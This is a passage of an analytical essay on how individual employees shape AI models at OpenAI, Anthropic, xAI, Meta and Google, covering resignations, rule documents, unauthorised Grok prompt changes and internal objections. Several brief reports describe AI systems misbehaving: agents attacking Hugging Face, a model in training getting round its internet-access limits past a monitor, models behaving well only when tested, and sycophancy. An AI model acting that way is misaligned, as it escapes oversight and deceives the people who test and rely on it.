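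The exit of Anthropic's founders did not stop OpenAI from building more capable models. It created another employer for researchers who distrust OpenAI, as Leike's move shows, which makes a threat to leave more credible. It also added a competitor to a race that many of the same researchers consider dangerous. Anthropic's founding shows that dissenters can gain great influence by leaving. Whether the world is safer as a result can't be known, because that depends on what the founders would have achieved by staying and whether another company would have taken Anthropic's place.

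### The resignations of 2026

Safety researchers at both companies quit publicly in the same week of February 2026 (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma, led Anthropic's safeguards research team. The team worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on models' tendency to flatter users, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), an article on an anonymous website. In an open letter, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people at the company to let values govern their actions.

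Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape its pricing and early safety policies, resigned two days later with a more specific complaint. She attacked the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT in an essay for the New York Times, according to *The Safety Exodus*, another unsigned web article.

This evidence doesn't show that either resignation changed a company's decision. Sharma's warning was so general that almost anything Anthropic did afterwards could count as heeding or ignoring it. OpenAI's response to Hitzig's warning can be checked, because the company either runs advertisements or doesn't, but she was objecting to a decision it had already made. A resignation at that stage is more likely to affect how a company carries out its plan than whether it goes ahead.

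David Robinson's resignation, which he explained in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, is the best documented of the three. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches. Probably few employees below the top executives had more discretion over how the company described and measured its risks.

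Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture, particularly its practice of releasing systems, finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. He argued that trial and error guarantees occasional failures, which become more dangerous as models become more capable. He pointed to two incidents. In the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. After OpenAI had improved its security, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

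He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, so that one human mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster. He also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested, behave well, and then act differently in real use.

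Robinson's account is evidence against relying on good hiring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He still thought the company was taking too little care as it hurried from one launch to the next. This fits the research on workplaces, in which competition and hard goals led ordinary people into misconduct. He also noted that Anthropic, despite its founders' intentions, had admitted that it accidentally switched off some of its own protections by using the wrong settings.

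OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the longer reply that ynet published, the company added that it does not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary.

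When the essay appeared, OpenAI had just cancelled the launch of its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The essay can't have caused these decisions, because they came before it. The incidents are enough to explain them, though Robinson or his colleagues may have argued for the same steps inside the company, and the framework he helped to write may have made those steps easier to take.

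Any effect of Robinson's departure on later decisions will be hard to isolate. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with his own warning a month earlier, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had already backed a slower pace. OpenAI had also recently given a board seat to someone whose warning of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control Robinson cited in his essay. As a director, that person has formal power that Robinson never had. According to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, Robinson acknowledged that he was still working out how to put his proposal into practice, so OpenAI could agree with much of his criticism without committing to anything specific.

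## What a single employee can change in a product

How much an employee can change depends on how much discretion her job gives her, which varies a lot between the jobs that shape a model's behaviour. Employees write the rules for how a model should act, the guidelines for grading its answers in training and the system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives a deployed model), and they set the thresholds for tests. Each task involves personal judgement that may affect millions of users.

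| What an employee writes | What she decides | How it reaches users | What can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule | What the model should do in a type of case | Through training, usually slowly | Reviewers, or training that fails to teach the rule |
| Grading guideline | Which answers score well in training | Through training | Reviewers, or tests of the finished model |
| System prompt | What a model already in use should do | Almost at once | A compulsory second approval, or users who notice |
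| Test threshold | How bad a result must be to delay a release | Through the release decision | Managers who question or overrule the result |

An employee can use her own judgment on a change unless someone else has to approve it before it ships. Even when a rule has been approved, a later technical choice can keep the model from following it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more likely to flatter and agree with users (more "sycophantic"), which went against OpenAI's behaviour rules. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' guidelines, OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training. Whoever set those weights probably affected users more that month than the people who wrote the rule.

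People who test models have a less obvious kind of discretion, because many tests use another AI model to judge the answers and someone has to choose that judge. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested GPT-4o against the rules OpenAI treats as absolute. GPT-4o broke them 35.0% of the time according to one judge, 22.5% according to a second and 42.5% according to a third. If a company refused to release any model that broke the rules more than 30% of the time, the employee who picked the judge would have decided whether GPT-4o was released. The ranking of models hardly changed with the judge, so her choice would matter less if the company instead required each model to do better than the last one.

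### Who writes the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the company's document, *Claude's Constitution*, and its acknowledgements name her as the primary author. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on hard constraints (the few things Claude must never do), and was mainly responsible for revising the draft of autumn 2025. Co-founders Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan also made large contributions.

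Anthropic thanks another 34 employees, including its chief executive, for feedback. It also names 17 outside commenters, including two Catholic clergymen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in protest. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. The list doesn't show what any reviewer changed or who gave the final approval.

Askell still has unusual influence for someone who isn't a top executive, because Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to keep all other guidance consistent with it. Her influence also depends on the company continuing to consult her. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to promise to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the text, and to say publicly if it overrode either.

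OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment on the spec or propose a change, and that a group from several departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of the spec, and the article does not name them.

In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and OpenAI counts an answer that dwells on the ethics of selling tobacco as a violation. An employee who thinks the model should discourage tobacco can propose the opposite rule, but she has to convince the people who approve changes, and a colleague can argue against her. Many people at OpenAI have a small say over the text, and nobody there seems to have as much say as Askell has at Anthropic.

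The two documents also differ in approach. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules. OpenAI relies more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority, and doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. Both companies sell similar products to similar customers, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The writers' values may explain some of it, but so may those of the executives who chose the writers.

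### How much the documents change the models

Anthropic certainly trains Claude on its document. The programmer Willison (2026) recounted that a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values before Anthropic published the text, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used it in training. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed its use in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores. However, a model may be able to recite a rule without following it.

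The evidence on compliance is mixed. *SpecEval* audited 16 models from six developers and found that Anthropic's were the most compliant, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% compliance with an earlier version of the constitution. OpenAI reported that its models had become significantly better at following the Model Spec since the first version, but attributed some of the gain to changes in the policies. Neither result shows that the document caused the behaviour, because a model might have behaved that way without it.

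Rhodes and Singer designed a better test of this. They scored models against both companies' documents, including three models from Google and Meta, which had no part in writing either. Two Claude models scored 13.4 and 12.1 points higher out of 100 on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. The three unrelated models also scored higher on Anthropic's, by 9.6 points on average, so most of the Claude models' gap is probably not an effect of training. Subtracting that average leaves advantages of 3.8 and 2.5 points, small enough to be chance. GPT-4o did slightly worse on OpenAI's document than the comparison predicted, but that difference could also be chance.

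GPT-4o is a poor test of the Model Spec's influence, because OpenAI released the version tested 16 months before the version of the document in the study. So Rhodes and Singer added GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the document. On a matched set of questions, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's absolute rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models broke the same rules only 22.0% and 23.2% of the time, although Anthropic had no reason to train them on OpenAI's text. These rates probably overstate how often all the models break the absolute rules, because the researchers left out 88 rules that they could test only by asking for prohibited content, and models tend to follow rules of that kind.

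The study suggests that a company's training as a whole matters more than the wording of its rules. It doesn't rule out an effect from the documents, since they describe many of the same behaviours and this method can't detect an effect on behaviour that both companies want. OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may depart from the text. For example, training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. An employee who wins an argument over a sentence therefore changes what the company is aiming for, but may not change the product.

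### The unauthorised changes to Grok

A change to a system prompt reaches users much faster. In February 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X noticed a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. The line instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could find it because xAI let people inspect Grok's prompts.

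Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved and said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, which he took as a sign that the system was working as it should. That fairly describes how users caught the problem, but if his account is right, one employee could put a politically loaded instruction into a public product without anyone else's approval.

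A more conspicuous change followed at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had often promoted, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, since chatbot answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. The replies appeared to have stopped by the next day.

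In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised more checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

### Why outsiders could not check xAI's account

xAI did not name the person responsible in May or explain how the change got past review. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement strongly implied an insider had done it but never used the wording one would expect if that person were an employee. Grok itself produced a post blaming "some rogue employee", which many people shared. That post is worthless as evidence, because a chatbot can generate a plausible story without access to any investigation.

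An outsider would have needed internal records to verify the company's account, showing who edited the prompt, what instructions that person had received and who approved the edit. The published prompts contain none of this, and they also turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text encouraging it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) found that this text had never appeared in the published prompt history and concluded that updating the repository by hand was inadequate. By November the repository covered several versions of Grok, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), but outsiders still had to trust that it matched the prompts in use.

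A prompt may also be too simple an explanation. Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt change could make other companies' models produce racist output. If Bicking is right, a model's training determines how much damage one person can do by editing its prompt. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February instruction. Training might explain that too, although an unpublished instruction could have had the same effect.

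Musk, as the owner, could change Grok without breaking any rules. The radio station WUSF (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper ran 41 political questions through Grok with the successive prompts xAI had used. The newspaper found that the company had repeatedly moved the public version towards conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints.

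Musk's opinions could reach users even without a written instruction. xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said in order to give a matching answer. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

None of this proves that Musk ordered the changes in February or May. An employee could have guessed what would please him, which is the kind of behaviour research on workplace conditions would predict. If so, the employee's own values explain less of the change than xAI's account suggests.

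### Approved rules at Meta

Review would have stopped an employee from changing Grok on her own only if the reviewers disagreed with her. At Meta, legal, policy and ethics reviewers approved something much worse, internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic exchanges with minors. The guidelines, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, defined acceptable chatbot answers for staff and contractors. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages errors and removed them after the reporter asked about them.

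A guideline like this permits a chatbot to flirt with a child, though it doesn't require it, so the people who build and grade the chatbot have no reason to correct such an answer. Unlike the users who read Grok's prompt, Meta's users could not see the guideline, and the public learned of it only because a journalist obtained the document.

Having several reviewers gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of catching a bad passage. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same passages, that rises to 20%. Lawyers, policy staff and ethicists may also each assume that someone else will object. If the Meta reviewers did notice the passages and accepted them, the problem was their judgement or their instructions, and adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

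It isn't publicly known who first wrote the passages or whether anyone objected, so the case can't be blamed on one bad employee. Approval turned the writer's judgement into company policy. The May change to Grok reached users within hours and was gone in about a day, whereas Meta's rule stayed in force until an outsider challenged it. In these cases one person could change a product quickly, but behaviour that lasted had usually been approved, and Meta's reviewers approved a rule they should have rejected. An employee who wants to keep a bad rule out therefore has her best chance while it is still a draft, because once colleagues in three departments have approved it, she has to persuade them that they were wrong.

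## Raising objections inside the company

An employee who notices a problem with a model usually can't stop its release herself. She has to find and tell a colleague who is responsible for that kind of problem, and hope the colleague can alert someone with authority over the release before the launch date.

An objection can fail at several steps. Suppose an employee who notices a problem speaks up 60% of the time, finds someone responsible in 70% of those cases, and that person takes the matter to a decision-maker in 60% of them. If the decision-maker then acts in time on 40% of these objections, only about 10% of the problems that employees notice lead to a change. Getting employees to speak up every time would raise that to 17%, while doubling how often the decision-maker acts in time would raise it to 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a company can sincerely encourage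 openness and still change very little.

### Two studies of people who objected

Two detailed interview studies published in 2023 mostly describe the industry before the boom that followed ChatGPT. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what happened next. The participants were volunteers, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee was working for one of the largest technology companies at the time.

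*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) covers bigger employers, with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI, meaning efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study probably misses the employees under the tightest restrictions. Both studies also rely mainly on the objectors' own accounts, and some of the managers who overruled them may have been right.

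### Where objections get lost

Some people never speak up, often because they can't afford to lose the job. Engineers interviewed by Widder and colleagues cited dependants, medical conditions and the cost of living. One pointed out that a colleague on an employer-sponsored visa may have to leave the country if he loses his job and can't quickly find another. A friendly boss could also make it harder to object. One interviewee found it easier to challenge his manager because they worked remotely and had little personal connection.

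Software developers in general seem to keep quiet about their objections. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. Staff at frontier AI companies worry less about rent, but they have more equity to lose and face the same visa problem.

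An employee who does speak up may find that nobody takes responsibility for the problem. Some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff, who didn't know the model as well as the team that built it. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had a responsible AI team. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. Frequent reorganisations (one intern had three bosses in three months) made this worse by breaking up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended on.

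Even a willing colleague may lack the power to act. Most of the ethics staff could not require a change before a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money, so the ethics staff had to persuade them. One ethics worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

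Objections are also less likely to succeed when they ask the company to give up more. When one engineer noticed an error in simulations of construction cranes, his colleagues investigated eagerly because the industry had recently had several serious accidents. When he later objected to rounding the coordinates of houses, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance, the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee of a payday lender never raised his main concern, because it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the business. At an AI developer, a tester who finds a faulty safeguard is in a similar position to the engineer who found the crane error, while a researcher who thinks the company shouldn't build superhuman AI is in a similar position to the payday lender's employee.

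Many of the remaining objections fail because they come too close to the launch date. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when any major change meant a delay. Consultations at the design stage went better because the team could still change direction easily. But an engineer can sometimes win at the last moment if the company needs their cooperation. One engineer who worked on hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

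Widder and colleagues disputed Belfield's view that AI workers formed an organised community with considerable leverage, because none of the AI workers in their study saw themselves as organised. But their sample was mostly contractors and engineers at smaller or non-technology firms, so Belfield may still be right about the few hundred researchers whom a frontier developer can't easily replace.

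### What has changed since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, one concerned employee often did the ethics work on her own initiative, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for harmful biases. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist posts, internal audits and standard procedures. Some employees' performance targets now include the quality of their safety and ethics documentation, which partly answers the complaint that companies reward only launches.

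These changes make it easier to find someone responsible but don't necessarily give that person authority. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Those papers span the whole period, so we can't tell from the count whether the problem has eased. More than half of the review's authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have a good view of the industry but may also be inclined to notice its progress.

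Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures). They found that resistance and inertia inside organisations weakened the work, and that subtler harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and newcomers are probably poorly placed to tell a product manager to delay a launch.

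Safety frameworks now give employees a formal way to raise objections. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because the text did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation.

### Do internal reporting systems work?

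The largest body of data on internal reports comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others submitted to more than 1,000 US listed companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and online reporting systems. US law requires listed companies to have such a system, but according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, companies vary widely in how they use theirs.

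Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that the researchers counted a company as a more active user of its internal whistleblowing system if more people made reports, the reports contained more information and management followed them up more often. In a summary of the findings that NAVEX Global (2018) published, companies one standard deviation more active had 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The anti-corruption research centre U4 cites the same research as showing that companies with more reports also paid less in government fines.

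A large number of reports may therefore be a good sign. Yet according to the 2018 summary, many executive teams said their goal was to have none. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the reporting system exists.

This doesn't show that collecting more reports would reduce a company's lawsuits. The more active companies were also older and more profitable, and good management might produce both trust in the reporting system and fewer lawsuits. But companies with more misconduct also have more to report, which would hide some of the benefit. A better test would be to publicise the system heavily at randomly chosen branches of a company and compare them with the others.

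The results also apply imperfectly to AI safety. Lawsuits and fines depend on someone having broken a law, but releasing a model after too little testing may be legal and may not harm anyone until years later. Managers have clear grounds to act on a report of fraud, but when they hear that a model might be dangerous, they have to judge evidence on which experts disagree.

Internal reports also don't help if the people at the top never see them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that senior managers and directors may not know whether their own staff are following the framework. They suggest hiring outside reviewers, to whom employees may reveal problems they have kept from senior management. But employees might censor themselves with a reviewer too, especially if the company can find out who said what.

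Public cases make internal objections look less effective than they are. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, documented six who gave their names, all of whom had tried internal channels before going outside the company. But an employee who gets a problem fixed internally has no reason to become a whistleblower, so a list of whistleblowers leaves out the successes.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

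In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to AIWI, which did not ask the companies in its cases for comment, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they said. That December, Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

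Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, gave the company's side in an email to staff, writing that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though internal review needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) opened with an essay that accused Google of discrediting Gebru and trying to silence her.

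According to AIWI, the case led to an open letter signed by 7,000 people, an inquiry from the US Congress and changes to the structure of Google's AI ethics work. Google's chief executive apologised to staff who had come to doubt their place at the company because of the episode. In February 2021 Google appointed Marian Croak to lead a new centre for responsible AI and promised better procedures for sensitive departures. It also fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying she had broken its security rules.

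The protests probably caused some of these changes, because the new procedures directly addressed the protesters' complaints. But the changes didn't restore the influence of the people who had objected, since both leaders of the Ethical AI team had gone. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, and Google went on building language models. The case may also have made other employees more cautious, because many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as evidence that speaking up is risky for people from marginalised backgrounds.

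### Superalignment's missing computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI doubled its computing power, the promised amount would be only 10% of the total.

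Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned the same month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating its work into other research. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

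The two objectors led the team responsible for the problem, one of them had co-founded OpenAI, and the company had publicly promised the team computing power. They still depended on other people to allocate it, and neither a lack of courage nor the lack of a responsible team can explain why they didn't get it. If two leaders that senior could not get the promised resources, a junior employee with the same complaint would have had almost no chance.

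The team may have suffered partly because Sutskever could no longer protect it, and not only because the company preferred products to safety. He had initially supported the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he probably lost influence when Altman returned. Fortune's sources and Leike may also have given a one-sided account. OpenAI's internal records of how it divided its computing power would show whether they did.

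### Mission Alignment and shorter tests

OpenAI dissolved its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026. That is weaker evidence of a decline in safety work, because the team focused more on the company's founding mission than on testing particular models.

Still, the dissolution was part of a pattern. AIWI counts two dedicated safety teams that OpenAI disbanded in under two years, though its summary doesn't name them. If Miles Brundage's AGI readiness group is included, then in 21 months OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term risks or purpose of its technology.

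The reported change to testing in 2025 affects releases more directly. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary of what insiders disclosed, testers had previously had about six months, and had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI had also tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released.

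OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the released ones. Automation can run known tests much faster, but it helps less with dangers that testers discover only by experimenting with a model for weeks, which were the ones the insiders worried about. Even if a shorter test finds every problem, it leaves a worried tester less time to persuade her manager. A result from the second month of a six-month test can be discussed for four more months, while a result from a week-long test has to be discussed with the launch team waiting.

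### Lost influence or work spread across the company?

When a company closes a safety team, it usually says that the work will continue elsewhere. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google, Twitter and later OpenAI, in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows and gradually cuts their funding. After some of them protest, the company disbands the team in a reorganisation and says its work is everyone's responsibility.

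The company's explanation can be true, and interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest why moving safety staff into product teams might help. A separate team can become so isolated that product managers don't know it exists and product teams consult it too late. A specialist who sits with the engineers can object while the design is still easy to change.

She may also end up working for the product manager whose launch she wants to delay. A separate team has its own budget and a leader who can take a dispute to the chief executive. Once its members are moved to product teams, each has to argue alone with a manager who may also decide her promotion. Spreading the work this way helps with small problems that a product team is willing to fix, but it probably weakens objections to the launch itself.

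An outsider can judge a reorganisation by what happened to the people and resources. If the work really spread, the company should be able to show that it has at least as many people and as much computing power as before, and to name someone outside the product teams who can delay a release. It's also a good sign if the team's leader stays and endorses the change. Superalignment does badly on this test because both its leaders left, one complaining about resources. The Mission Alignment case is ambiguous because its leader stayed as chief futurist, but it's unclear from the new title whether anyone took over the work.

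OpenAI's safety staff still have some influence. In 2026, long after it dissolved Superalignment, the company cancelled a model launch when its own tests found safety problems. But Superalignment worked on how to control much more capable future systems, and that research rarely has a launch date or a customer. A company can get better at stopping dangerous releases while doing less of the research that would make later models safe. If that happened at OpenAI, its release tests would look reassuring for years before anyone noticed the decline in research.

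## Mass resignation threats and petitions against military work

Employees whose objections fail inside the company can sign a petition or threaten to resign together, which is harder for executives to ignore than a single objector. The results have been very mixed. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, but Google signed the contract anyway.

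### When a threat works

The leverage behind a threat to resign depends on what the company would lose and, as Belfield adds, on how well employees could bear their own costs. As a rough formula, a company that considers only its own interest should give way when

n × p × L > C

where n is the number of people threatening to leave, p is the chance that each of them really will, L is the company's loss from each departure, and C is the cost of doing what they ask.

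Suppose 100 engineers threaten to quit over a contract worth $200 million. If the company expects ten of them to leave, at a cost of $2 million each, its expected loss is $20 million, so it keeps the contract. Now suppose the threat comes from ten researchers, each of whom the company thinks is 60% likely to leave, at a cost of $50 million each. The expected loss is then $300 million, and the company should drop the contract.

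Scarce skills raise L, and a good offer elsewhere raises p. Acting together raises n and can also raise L, because a company that loses a whole team at once has nobody left to train the replacements. A modest demand lowers C. In April 2018, for example, 50 researchers promised to boycott all work with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon said it would not work on such weapons, a commitment that probably required it to give up little.

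AI workers seem more willing to quit than technology workers in general. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

The formula leaves out some things managers care about. An executive might refuse a demand she could easily meet, because conceding would encourage more petitions. She might also give way to a petition that carries no threat, if she fears the publicity or decides the signatories are right.

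### How a few people can start or stop a revolt

Employees deciding whether to join a protest watch what their colleagues do, since an employer can punish one signatory much more easily than half the company. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before she will. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

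His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there.

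The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among respectable citizens. By the same reasoning, a failed petition doesn't show that most employees were content, and a successful one doesn't show that they all felt strongly.

In the general model, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r is acting now, the share acting in the next round is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under his formula, only about four of them act if the standard deviation is 12, but all 100 act if it is 13. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the slightly wider spread means enough people have low thresholds to keep the protest growing.

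Real groups may be less sensitive than this to the exact mix of thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior reduces that sensitivity. In the crowd where only one person rioted, someone with a threshold of 2 might join early on impulse, and the riot would then spread to everybody.

Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. An AI engineer on an employer-sponsored visa should likewise have a higher threshold than a citizen with vested shares. Organisers can help cautious colleagues by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only if enough people sign, so that nobody has to be the first to sign publicly.

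### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to Beltran (2023), *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*. By late Monday morning, more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Shontell (2023), *The OpenAI saga is far from over*. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

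The threshold model would predict a rise like that. Someone who hesitates to be the fiftieth signatory may sign readily once there are 500, because the board can't punish that many people and refusing has become more conspicuous than signing. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, signed after staff put pressure on him over the weekend. Some of the later signatories may have cared much less than the first.

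The threat was strong on every part of the formula. OpenAI could not have replaced its staff quickly enough to matter, and Microsoft had promised to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any other employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary. This was much better than an ordinary job offer because employees could keep their colleagues and their boss. The head of Salesforce also offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

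Meeting the demand would also require very little of the company. Most of the burden would fall on the directors, who would have to reverse their own decision and resign.

At first the board was willing to find out whether people would leave, and some signatories probably would have stayed. But even if two-thirds of them had been bluffing, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, nearly a third of its staff.

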